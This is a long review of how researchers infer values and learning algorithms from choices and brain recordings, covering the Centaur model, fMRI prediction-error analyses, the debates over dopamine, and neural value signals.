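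When trained on one animal at a time, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices to beat the standard models, but people in these experiments made only 150 to 200 each. To solve this, Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to match the large network's predictions. Each small network therefore relies partly on how other people behave.

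An advantage of small networks is that researchers can examine how they work. In one fitted to a monkey's choices, an unrewarded option's value drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in standard models of forgetting. Adding this drift to a standard model made it predict almost as well as the network. This answers Nassar and Gold's concern that comparing known models can't show what all of them lack. If a network predicts better than every known model, the models are all missing something, and examining the network may help researchers find it.

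Fitting a network to choices doesn't separate values from other influences on choice. The simplest networks have a single internal number, which in effect sets the odds of choosing one option over the other. In one monkey's network, repeated rewards led to a stronger preference for one option than for the other. The network's predictions would be the same whether the monkey valued rewards from that option more or found that option easier to choose. Researchers also have to tell the network which outcomes are rewards, so the method relies on an assumption about what the animal wants.

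In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) replace individual parts of a conventional model with neural networks and test which parts are necessary. Symbolic model discovery has a similar aim. A program searches for a short formula or piece of code that predicts people's choices and that researchers can read directly. Either method could produce a rule that is as clear as the delta rule but more accurate. Someone would still have to decide which term represents what the person wants, as with the unnamed variables in the poker program.

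### Centaur and its critics

The largest learned model of human choice is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned a language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicts the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models do, and it also generalizes to changed cover stories, modified tasks and some new domains.

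Centaur's accuracy depends partly on being given each person's earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice from their real history and generating a whole sequence from scratch. In three tasks, Centaur predicted well, but the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people repeat their last choice 80% of the time and pick the better of two options 75% of the time. A model that captures only the repetition predicts the next choice quite well. When it generates choices itself, it picks the better option only half the time, because nothing in the model favours that option.

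Other researchers removed crucial information about the task from Centaur's input, and it still predicted choices much better than the standard cognitive models. Some of its success must therefore come from patterns in the choices themselves. Because Centaur predicts well with so little information about what people were trying to do, its accuracy is unlikely to come from inferring their goals.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's performance is not enough to show that a system works as people do, and that researchers should assess its internal structure separately. Both objections are to Centaur as a theory of the mind, and it can still be useful as a predictor, for instance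 as a target for simpler models. But like Christiano's lookup table, it is limited for inferring values because it doesn't mark any choice as a mistake.

### What the usual checks can miss

Parameter recovery is one of three common ways to check a fitted model. Researchers simulate people with known settings, fit the same model to the simulated choices and see whether they get those settings back. Sugawara and Katahira did this for their online experiment and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between the true and recovered values. This shows that the task provides enough information to estimate the settings if the model is right. Nassar and Gold's fixed-rate model recovered the correct values when the simulated subjects had a fixed learning rate, but gave wrong values when the learning rate varied.

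In model recovery, researchers simulate data from each candidate model and check whether their method picks the model that produced them. This can reveal a biased method. Collins found that BIC penalised her more complex models too heavily, so she used AIC. Ritz and colleagues found that their score favoured falling thresholds even when the true threshold was fixed. They kept their conclusion because the bias was about ten times smaller than the difference in the real data. But model recovery tests only the candidate models, so if Palminteri and colleagues had run it on their original list, it could not have revealed a habit that builds up over several choices.

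The third check is to simulate behaviour from the fitted model and compare it with what people did. The other two checks don't make this comparison, which exposed the problems in both Collins's and Ritz and colleagues' cases. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives another example from a variant of the two-step task. The fitted model indicated a high degree of planning, but after a reward people repeated their choices even less often than a model with no planning predicted. The paper suggests that people may have forgotten some of what they had learned because they had six options to keep track of.

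The comparison reveals a fault only if researchers look at the right feature of behaviour. All the models in Collins's study reproduced how accuracy fell as the number of pictures grew. Their failure showed only when she counted which wrong keys people had pressed before. Different models can also reproduce the same feature, as models with habit and models with unequal learning rates do.

All three checks also use the rewards the experimenter assumed, so none can distinguish someone who cares little about points from someone who chooses erratically. Researchers can learn more by changing what an outcome is worth. In a standard test for habit, they train an animal to press a lever for food, feed it until it is full, and see whether it still presses. If it stops, it was probably pressing for the food. If it continues, the pressing is probably a habit, although someone who saw only the record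 of presses could also suppose that the animal likes pressing levers.

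## Brain recordings as a test of how people learn

An animal that presses a lever purely out of habit doesn't need to track how good the food is. In an animal that is learning from rewards, something in the brain should change whenever the food is better or worse than expected. A brain recording might therefore distinguish between two learning algorithms that predict the same presses. To look for such signals, researchers have mainly used fMRI in people and measured dopamine, a chemical messenger closely tied to reward learning, in animals.

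### How model-based fMRI works

Model-based fMRI compares brain activity with quantities calculated from a learning model. A typical study has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a learning algorithm, usually the delta rule, and fit its settings to people's choices.
2. They run the fitted algorithm on the outcomes each person received and calculate the prediction error on every trial.
3. They search for brain regions where activity rises and falls with those prediction errors, allowing for the few seconds that blood oxygen takes to respond.

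The search is a regression. If y is the brain signal on a trial and δ is the calculated prediction error, the researchers estimate b in

y = b × δ + noise.

The coefficient b measures how strongly the region responds to prediction errors. If b is reliably above zero across a group of people, the researchers conclude that the region carries a prediction-error signal.

Researchers choose the algorithm first, so the scan can only show whether activity in some brain region follows the algorithm's output, and a wrong algorithm can produce output very similar to the right one's. Suppose a person who expects nothing wins 1, wins 1 again and then gets 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, her prediction errors are 1, 0.8 and −0.36. With a learning rate of 0.8, they are 1, 0.2 and −0.96. The correlation between the two lists is 0.96, so a region that follows one will seem to follow the other.

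Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, found the same in longer simulations. They simulated a brain signal from a learner with a learning rate of 0.5. The signal's correlation with the calculated prediction errors was 0.99 when they assumed the right rate and at least 0.94 when they assumed 0.2 or 0.8. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, had already analysed this effect mathematically. They concluded that even an extreme error in the learning rate does not substantially change the results, but that this robustness can make it harder to identify what a signal does.

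Nearly every learning rate fits the brain data, so a scan can help find regions involved in learning but is a poor way to determine the learning rate. *Stimulus-Dependent Adjustment of Reward Prediction Error in the Midbrain* describes an fMRI study in which the learning rate was not known in advance. The study tried eight values from 0.001 to 0.4 and compared the results of each with brain activity. Both models it tested still updated expectations by a fraction of the prediction error.

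### False differences between groups

A wrong learning rate is a bigger problem when researchers compare people. Several studies have reported that the brains of people with depression respond less to prediction errors than those of healthy people, while others have found no difference. Many such studies use one learning rate for everyone because individual estimates are noisy.

Katahira and Toyama simulated a comparison in which the true response was identical. Both groups had a b of exactly 1, but the 20 "patients" had a learning rate of 0.2 and the 20 "healthy" people had a rate of 0.4. The analysis assumed 0.3 for everyone. If α is the true learning rate and a is the assumed one, the average estimate of b in this task is

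b × (2 − a)(α + a) / (2(α + a − αa)).

This comes to 0.97 for the patients and 1.03 for the healthy people. The gap is small, but the estimates also had little noise, and Katahira and Toyama calculated that about half of such studies would find a statistically significant difference. In their simulated study, the groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (p = 0.039). The simulated patients only learned more slowly, but a reader would conclude that depression weakens the brain's response to reward.

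A stricter analysis makes the error larger. A brain region that responds only to reward will still correlate with prediction errors, because each prediction error includes the reward. Careful researchers therefore enter the reward and the expectation as separate variables and check that the signal rises with the reward and falls with the expectation. Only the expectation depends on the learning rate, so the whole error appears in the expectation's coefficient. The average estimate of that coefficient is 0.77 for the patients and 1.17 for the healthy people, and nearly every study of this size would report a false difference. Collecting more trials also makes the false difference easier to detect. The direction of the error depends on the task, and the error can shrink or reverse when the chance of reward drifts over time.

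Fitting a separate learning rate to each person removes this error only if the model assumes the right learning algorithm. Katahira and Toyama next simulated learners whose expectations of an unchosen option fade. In each trial, this forgetting moved those expectations 40% of the way to a default value in the simulated patients and 5% of the way in the simulated healthy people. When the fitted model left out forgetting, the patients' response to prediction errors looked 1.04 standard deviations weaker than the healthy people's, although the true responses were again identical. The difference disappeared when the model included forgetting.

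The simulations show that such errors could explain the conflicting results on depression, but not that they do. Some evidence supports this explanation. One study displayed the expected value of each option on the screen, so it needed no learning model, and it found no difference between patients and healthy people. Some evidence against the explanation comes from another study, which found that the response was still weaker in depression, and by just as much, when it fitted a learning rate to each person. However, its model did not include forgetting, and an earlier experiment had linked faster forgetting to depressive symptoms.

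### What a second regressor repairs

Chase (2023), in *A novel technique for delineating the effect of variation*, proposes a way to correct for a misjudged learning rate within the brain analysis. Slow and fast learners have prediction errors of similar size overall but differ in how quickly those errors shrink. Chase therefore adds a second variable to the regression, the change in the calculated prediction error from trial to trial. Adding some of this variable to the prediction error imitates a faster learner, and subtracting some imitates a slower one. Its coefficient then shows whether the assumed learning rate was too low or too high.

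Chase tested the idea on 5,000 simulated people who differed both in learning rate and in how effective the reward was for them. The second difference enters the prediction error as a multiplier λ:

prediction error = λ × outcome − expectation.

λ is the more useful number for inferring values, because it is larger for people who care more about the reward. In the usual analysis, b depended mostly on λ and less on the learning rate. With the extra list, the second coefficient followed the learning rate closely and was almost unaffected by λ.

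The repair works less well with realistic noise. Chase simulated two blocks of 100 trials for each person and compared the estimates from the two blocks. Agreement was 0.27 for b and 0.17 for the second coefficient, where 1 is perfect. Even with 400 trials, BIC favoured the longer model in fewer than 12% of cases. A researcher could therefore rarely tell from the scan alone that the assumed learning rate was wrong.

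People also differ in how strongly their blood oxygen responds to the same neural activity. When Chase let this vary, the correlation between b and λ after 400 trials was only 0.42. It rose to 0.74 when he corrected for the differences, which he knew because he had set them in the simulation. A larger b could therefore mean that a person cares more about the reward or that her blood vessels respond more strongly. Katahira and Toyama also point out that doubling how much a person cares about the reward has exactly the same effect on the predicted signal as doubling how strongly the region responds to each unit of prediction error. As with the inverse temperature in choice data, no amount of similar data can separate the two.

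Chase's method also assumes the delta rule. It can correct a wrong learning rate, but it has no term for processes that the rule leaves out, such as forgetting.

### Electrodes inside the brain

*Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors* (Gueguen, Lopez-Persem and colleagues, 2021) reports far more precise recordings. They came from twenty patients with severe epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. The patients played a game in which they chose between two symbols. For some pairs, the better symbol won €1 three times in four and the worse one won €1 one time in four. For other pairs, the patients could lose €1 and had to learn which symbol to avoid.

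The researchers began with a model that combined the delta rule and Boltzmann choice. It predicted that patients would learn better from gains than from losses, because people who learn to avoid losses see few of them and so get less reinforcement than people who keep receiving gains. The patients did equally well in both conditions, choosing correctly 71% of the time. Adding a tendency to repeat the previous choice lowered the model's average BIC from 502 to 430 and allowed it to match the patients' equal performance.

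The fault in the first model had shown up in the patients' choices, not their brain activity. Adding repetition to the model hardly changed the average learning rate (from 0.27 to 0.26), so the two models probably gave similar prediction errors, and the recordings might not have revealed the fault. The average inverse temperature fell from 3.80 to 3.19, which means the first model had overstated how closely the patients' choices followed what they had learned. The new model may also be wrong, because it includes only the effect of the last choice, and Sugawara and Katahira found in other data that habit can build up over several choices.

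Gueguen and colleagues then compared the improved model's prediction errors with fast electrical activity at 1,694 recording sites. They focused on four regions where the signal rose with the size of the outcome and fell as the expectation rose. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex responded more to prediction errors about gains, while the anterior insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex responded more to those about losses.

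This is good evidence that these regions do more than register money won or lost, and it rules out the possibility that nothing in the patients' brains tracked expectations. But it doesn't show how the expectations form, since many learning algorithms would produce a signal that rises with outcomes and falls with expectations.

### The dispute over dopamine

Most of this work relies on a theory about dopamine. In the standard account, which *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* summarises, short bursts of activity in midbrain dopamine neurons signal the difference between predicted and actual outcomes. The brain uses this difference to update the values of situations and actions. To handle delayed rewards, the theory extends the delta rule:

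prediction error = reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation),

where V is the expected total reward and γ is the discount factor. An unexpected drop of juice produces a burst. Once a tone reliably predicts the juice, the burst comes at the tone, and if the juice then fails to arrive, activity dips. Many recordings fit this pattern. Researchers have also supported it with optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off.

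*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals learn backwards instead, by searching their memory for what came before an important event. Suppose a tone sounds ten times and a drop of sugar follows each time, but ten more drops arrive without a tone. Looking forwards from the tone, the animal would always find sugar, but looking backwards from the sugar, it would find a tone only half the time. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event has become important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

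The two theories usually predict similar dopamine responses, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain where evidence for the prediction-error account had been strongest. The table describes four of the tests.

| What the mice experienced | Prediction-error account | Backward learning | Result |
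|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar at random times, every 12 seconds on average | Response to sugar shrinks as the mice come to expect it | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| A familiar tone no longer brings sugar | Response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | Response outlasts the licking | Outlasted it |
| Extra sugar arrives between tones | No change in the response to the tone, if learning covers only the time from tone to sugar | Response falls quickly | Fell faster than when sugar stopped |
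| Two cues precede sugar, and light suppresses dopamine from the second cue onwards | Mice don't learn | Mice learn more slowly | Every mouse learned |

All eleven results favoured backward learning, but Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every version of the prediction-error account. That account needs an assumption about how an animal divides its experience into situations. Because researchers can choose this assumption freely, Jeong and colleagues describe such models as currently unfalsifiable. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) observer that allows any planner has the same freedom in choosing its assumptions.

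According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Qian and colleagues responded in defence of forward prediction by adding extra rewards to a task, either after a different cue or without one. Both kinds of reward reduce the share of rewards that followed the original cue, so simple backward learning should weaken the association between that cue and the reward in both cases. The rewards without a cue weakened it more, and Qian and colleagues concluded that animals learn forwards. *Memory erasure* argues that animals may treat different cues for the same reward as alike, so that a reward after any cue helps to preserve the original association. This could be true, but it defends backward learning by adding an assumption about how animals group events, which is the kind of flexibility that Jeong and colleagues criticised in the rival theory.

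*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* gives further evidence for the backward account. In mice, the learning rate per reward rose in proportion to the time between rewards, so total learning time stayed about the same even when the number of rewards varied twentyfold. A model that counts only trials would assign a high learning rate to the mice with widely spaced rewards and a low one to the others, which might be misread as a difference between the animals. According to the paper, this scaling follows from backward learning, but it could also be added to the prediction-error model by hand.

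### Dopamine as the speed of learning

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, question whether dopamine carries an error signal at all. In their model, a mouse adjusts its behaviour directly, without first learning what each situation is worth. A separate signal indicates whether the mouse did better or worse than expected, and dopamine sets how much the mouse changes its behaviour in response.

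In one experiment, thirsty mice were trained to expect sweetened water one second after a tone ended. Nine mice differed widely in their early dopamine response to the water. Those with larger responses were slower to collect the water several hundred trials later (correlation 0.81), and they licked less in anticipation. If that response were the error that drives learning, these mice should have learned more.

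The researchers then used light to roughly double the dopamine response to the water on selected trials. Five mice got the boost only when they had licked in advance, and six others only when they hadn't. The first group licked less, although it should have licked more if extra dopamine acted like extra reward. The second group licked more. Coddington and colleagues explain this by saying that the extra dopamine speeds up learning from the errors typical of each kind of trial. A mouse that licks in advance is already doing well, so it has more room to fall short of its expectations than to exceed them, and faster learning moves it away from licking. A mouse that hasn't licked tends to do better than it expected, so faster learning moves it towards licking.

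Much stronger and longer stimulation reversed the effect on the mice that had licked, making them lick more. Strong stimulation also made dopamine neurons respond to a new cue, while stimulation matched to a natural reward did not. This weakens earlier evidence that artificially triggered dopamine works like reward, at least where the stimulation was larger than anything the brain produces naturally. However, the groups in the key experiment were small, and the result comes from animals learning a task for the first time.

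*Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, a 2024 preprint by Mah, Golden and Constantinople, tested whether dopamine sets the learning rate in rats. The test used the fact that animals learn faster when their surroundings are changeable. If dopamine set the learning rate, it should have changed with how fast the rats were learning. Mah and colleagues found that it followed prediction errors regardless of the learning rate. The two studies are hard to reconcile fully, but dopamine may do different jobs when an animal learns a new skill and when it adjusts to changes in a familiar task.

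*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet et al., 2025) describes another kind of signal, the action prediction error, which is the difference between what an animal does and what it usually does in that situation. If an animal turns left after a certain sound 90% of the time, turning left produces an error of 0.1 and turning right an error of 0.9. Learning from this error strengthens whatever the animal did, whether or not a reward followed. Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to choose between actions according to a sound, and found dopamine activity matching such an error in the tail of the striatum, a different region from the one Jeong and Coddington studied. Manipulating this activity changed how the mice learned in the way a value-free signal should. The researchers concluded that the signal can't teach an animal which action brings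 reward, but works alongside the ordinary prediction error to make successful actions stable.

This provides a possible mechanism for the habit process that Collins inferred from people's mistakes, and for the choice trace in Sugawara and Katahira's model, which has the same form. It doesn't show that people use the mechanism.

### An observer that reads dopamine as reward

Suppose an observer measured café customers' dopamine and treated each response as a measure of how much the customer wanted the coffee. The observer would be wrong about different customers depending on which theory is true.

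| Theory | What a large response indicates | Customer it would misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The coffee was better than expected | A regular who loves the coffee and expects it to be good |
| Backward learning | The cup is an event whose cause is worth learning | A newcomer who loves her first cup but has little experience of the café |
| Speed of learning | She is about to change her behaviour a lot | Someone adjusting to a new routine, whatever she thinks of the coffee |
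| Action prediction error | She did something unusual | Someone who orders an unfamiliar drink by mistake |

Even under the standard theory, the observer needs the right learning rate to recover the value. Suppose a newcomer has a learning rate of 0.2 and starts from an expectation of 0, and each cup is worth 1 to her. Her prediction error is 1 for the first cup and 0.8⁹, or 0.13, for the tenth. An observer that sees only the tenth response and knows her learning rate can divide by 0.8⁹ and recover the value of 1. If it assumes a learning rate of 0.05, it divides by 0.95⁹ and gets 0.21. With clean recordings of all ten responses, it could avoid this mistake by inferring the learning rate, because each response would be 80% of the one before. To do so, it would have to know already that the signal is a prediction error.

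Other experiments also cast doubt on the idea that dopamine measures reward. Kutlu (2022) found that new but neutral stimuli evoke dopamine release in mice, and that the response fades as the stimuli become familiar. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the animals learned which events followed which cues. The cues became linked to the later events but did not become valuable in themselves. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which the reward came before the cue, and described dopamine errors as "a general teaching signal, not a value signal".

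Dopamine release also depends on whether an animal has to act. In *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release*, Goedhoop, Arbab and Willuhn (2023) gave two groups of rats the same cue and reward, but only one group had to press a lever. Both groups released the same amount of dopamine when the cue appeared, but the release continued only in the rats that had to press. An observer who judged value by total dopamine would conclude that the same food was worth more to those rats. The value of unpleasant events is also hard to infer from dopamine. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value*, rats' dopamine release did not depend on whether an unpleasant noise was 80 or 96 decibels.

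### What recordings can rule out

Brain recordings are most useful when two theories predict changes in opposite directions. For example, the growing response to random sugar is hard for a conventional prediction-error model to explain, however strong the signal or noisy the measurement. A correlation between the recordings and one model's prediction errors is much weaker evidence for that model. In Katahira and Toyama's forgetting simulation, the average correlation between the brain signal and the calculated prediction errors for the simulated patients was 0.667 under the right model and 0.619 under a model that left out forgetting. A researcher who tried only the model without forgetting would see a substantial correlation and have little reason to look for another model.

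We can also infer little about the rest of the brain from one region, since an algorithm that fails there might still run elsewhere. Jeong and colleagues recorded only in the nucleus accumbens, though they suspect that dopamine in other regions does not signal prediction errors either. Even a complete account of how someone learns would not fully explain how she acts on what she has learned. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* criticises models descended from Rescorla and Wagner's for predicting the strength of an association without specifying how it relates to behaviour.

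In people, fMRI has further limits, partly because blood oxygen responds slowly. Gueguen and colleagues explain that a region may respond positively to an expectation when the options appear and negatively to it when the outcome arrives. If the two moments are close together, the responses cancel and the scan shows nothing. Researchers can prevent this by varying the delay, but not all studies do. fMRI also doesn't measure dopamine directly. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* reports that fMRI activity in reward regions correlated with dopamine release measured by positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer. That supports using fMRI to find where the dopamine system is active, but fMRI can't distinguish between theories that differ over what happens within a second of a cue.

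Electrodes solve the timing problem, but surgeons place them where patients need them, so some regions have many recording sites and others few or none. The sharpest tests of the theories use light to switch dopamine neurons on and off in genetically modified animals. To apply the results to people, researchers have to assume that a thirsty mouse with its head held still learns about sugar in much the same way as a person learns about money or cafés. Gueguen and colleagues warn that differences in training and in the kind of reward may explain why human and monkey studies disagree. Researchers can also tell people how a task works, and better instructions in the two-step task made participants behave much more like planners. The learning algorithm a person uses may therefore depend on the instructions she receives, and experiments on mice can't test this.

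## Brain signals read as measures of value

An observer who doesn't know how a person forms expectations can infer little from her prediction errors about what she wants. Some researchers hope to avoid that problem by finding a signal that represents value itself. If activity in some brain region rose with how much a person wanted each thing in front of her, an observer could tell whether she wanted coffee more than tea by comparing two readings, without a model of how she learned about them or how she chooses.

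### A common scale for different goods

Many neuroeconomists, who study the brain activity behind economic choices, think the brain gives each option a number on a single scale, which they call a "common currency", and chooses by comparing the numbers. The evidence centres on the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, whose lower part is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports that reviews covering more than 200 data sets have linked activity in these areas to the values people place on food, lotteries, charitable donations and political options.

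Activity in a brain region that responds to many kinds of goods may not reflect their value. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that snacks, consumer goods, daily activities and environmental proposals all activated the same areas, to a statistically indistinguishable degree. But those areas included visual ones, and the pattern resembled a known attention network, so the shared activity may only show that people were looking at the pictures and thinking about them.

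Bundles of goods provide a stricter test. An animal may like a lot of juice A with a little of juice B as much as a little of A with a lot of B. A value signal should be the same for both bundles and rise for any bundle the animal prefers to them. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) found neurons with this property in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Other neurons there responded to the two juices separately.

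*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* describes a similar result in people who chose between pairs of milkshakes. Activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex followed their preferences. When participants bid for the milkshakes instead, their bids matched their choices, but the activity related to the bids was in the vmPFC and the dorsal striatum. An observer would therefore have to decide which regions to read as a measure of value.

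### Predicting choices from scans made without choosing

If the brain computes values automatically, a scan of someone only looking at goods should predict what they will choose later. Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from Non-Choice*, tested this with 20 items, including DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries. They used a separate lottery task to locate the brain areas that track value, then recorded activity there while participants looked at each item. After the scan, participants chose between every pair of items twice.

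The researchers predicted that people would choose whichever item had produced more activity. Webb and colleagues report that this was right for 56% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right for 83% of choices between the items furthest apart in the brain ranking, but each person's ranking of 20 items has only one such pair. Participants changed their choice in only 9.3% of repeated pairs, so a method that named one favourite for each pair could have been right up to about 95% of the time.

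Webb and colleagues reanalysed these data and found a "startling degree" of measurement error. In model-based fMRI, scanner noise makes the estimates less certain but doesn't bias them. Predicting choices reverses the regression, so noise in the brain signal pushes its estimated effect towards zero. In a simple linear regression, the effect shrinks by the factor

variance of true activity / (variance of true activity + variance of measurement error).

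If the measurement error has three times the variance of the true brain activity, the activity's estimated effect on choices is a quarter of its real size. An observer could then conclude that the person chooses almost at random, when the weak effect is due to scanner noise. Webb and colleagues found that, even after allowing for differences in signal strength, brain data predicted choices about as well as the items' prices and quality ratings did. Combining all three improved the predictions.

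*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2014) made the test harder. Levy and colleagues had asked people every few trials whether they would buy an item, which may have led them to think about buying throughout. Smith and colleagues showed hungry participants 100 snacks, three times each, without telling them that they would later have to choose. Participants then chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with no snack appearing in more than one pair. The researchers fitted a model to predict choices from activity across the whole brain, using 48 of the pairs, and tested it on the other two. Because the snacks in those two pairs were new to the model, it couldn't succeed just by recognising which snack a person was looking at.

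In Smith and colleagues' 2013 working paper, 27 of the 35 participants kept still enough for their data to be used. For just over half of the 27, the model predicted 68.2% of choices correctly. Its predicted probabilities for these people were also roughly right. When the predicted probability of a choice rose by 10 percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about 8. For the rest, the model was right less than 60% of the time and was not clearly better than guessing. Webb and colleagues give the success rate as 61%, presumably an average over all 27. Predictions of a whole group's average valuations were better, and models fitted to one group worked moderately well on another.

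These results show that a passive scan contains information about later choices, but the information need not come from a value signal. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy, using one frontal region and one visual region. *Neural predictors of purchases* (2007) scanned people while they decided whether to buy, and found that liking for a product and dismay at its price corresponded to activity in different regions. Activity in each region improved predictions beyond self-report alone, so brain data can add to self-report without providing a single measure of value.

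All these studies also use choices to check their brain readings. Smith and colleagues say that their method "reveals preferences", meaning that it identifies what a person would choose. If someone always takes crisps out of habit, the best-fitting model will learn whatever brain activity goes with taking crisps. Like Christiano's perfect predictor, this model won't mark any of the person's choices as a mistake.

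### The case against stored values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, question whether the brain routinely computes values. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth that applies to the item on its own and can be compared with the number for any other good. They accept that people can work out such numbers when necessary, but think people usually choose in other ways. They compare the usual theory to assuming that a good billiards player must be calculating angles.

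One alternative is a rule of thumb for comparing options one feature at a time. For example, someone looking for a flat might take the cheaper one if the rents differ by at least £50 a month, and otherwise take the larger one.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 40 m² |
| B | £940 | 50 m² |
| C | £980 | 60 m² |

She prefers B to A and C to B because each is larger, but she prefers A to C because it is £80 cheaper. No set of numbers, one for each flat, can produce all three choices. An observer that assumes Boltzmann choice would have to treat at least one choice as noise, even though she followed her rule every time.

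Hayden and Niv also argue that the neural evidence is weaker than it looks. Attention, arousal and preparation for movement all vary with value and affect the same brain regions. In an early recording from monkeys, neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, which suggests that the signal reflected a comparison between the options rather than the value of B itself. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* found both kinds of signal in epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains as they bid for snacks. Activity at some orbitofrontal sites rose with the value a patient stated, while activity at other sites also depended on the value of earlier offers.

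Neurons that identify an option can also look as if they encode its value. Suppose each neuron responds to three options at three different strengths unrelated to value. There are six possible orders, so one neuron in six will respond most to the best option and least to the worst, and another one in six will do the opposite. The responses of a third of the neurons would therefore rise or fall steadily with value. Hayden and Niv report that real orbitofrontal recordings contain neurons of both kinds, along with a majority that show no relationship to value.

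They propose a test based on addition. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice shown together for the first time should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this. The bundle experiments in monkeys are similar but didn't test whether values add up. In those experiments, different mixtures of juice produced the same signal when the animals liked them equally, which is hard to explain if the neurons only identify the options. In a test with a single juice, the neurons might just be tracking the amount of liquid, so a convincing test would need to add different goods together.

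Reinforcement learning doesn't require values for individual actions. An "actor-critic" algorithm has one part that estimates how good a situation is and another that learns which action to take. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the strengths of the four actions may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner behaves optimally, but an observer who read those strengths as values would conclude that the fourth action, which also yields 3 drops, was worthless.

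Hayden and Niv also cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes won money and, separately, between two that sometimes lost it. When later offered the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, people tended to choose the one that lost money. Hayden and Niv say that learned values cannot explain this, since the winning option is clearly worth more. But learned values could explain it if people store each option's value relative to the average of its pair. If the winning options are worth 0.75 and 0.25 and the losing ones −0.25 and −0.75, the worse winning option is 0.25 below its pair's average and the better losing option is 0.25 above its own. The experiment still supports their main claim, because such relative values are not a common currency, and an observer who treated them as one would infer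 that people like losing money.

### Separating a value from a bias

The deepest problem Hayden and Niv raise is that the evidence for value neurons is circular. Researchers identify these neurons by their correlation with choices. To show that the neurons represent value and not just preference, researchers would need cases where the two differ, but they have no independent measure of value with which to identify such cases.

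In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) claim that brain recordings can resolve this circularity. Two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices, offered either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys favoured the second. They may have valued a juice more when it came second, or valued it the same in either position but made errors when comparing the two offers. Their choices are consistent with both explanations.

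The researchers recorded from 183 cells whose activity tracked the value of one of the offers. These cells did not show the bias towards the second offer, which appeared only in activity related to the comparison. A separate bias towards the juice the monkey generally preferred appeared even later, shortly before the movement. Shi and colleagues conclude that both biases reduced the value the monkeys obtained. The monkeys also chose less consistently when the offers came in sequence, and their value signals were weaker in that condition.

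This is the most useful result for an observer, because the recording separates some mistakes from the values behind them, which choices alone cannot do. It also partly answers Hayden and Niv, since the supposed value signal did not simply follow the animals' preferences. But researchers originally labelled these cells by comparing their activity with values inferred from choices. They then have to assume that the earlier signal is the monkey's value and that anything added later is an error. Under the same assumption, the café customer's choice of tea would count as a mistake if the waiter influenced her brain activity after her preference for coffee had formed.

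It is also unclear how far choices depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which electrical stimulation there changed monkeys' choices as expected if the area signals value. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that experiments that damaged or silenced the area have had conflicting results. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the area for simple choices between outcomes they have already experienced. They think it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict value, among other things.

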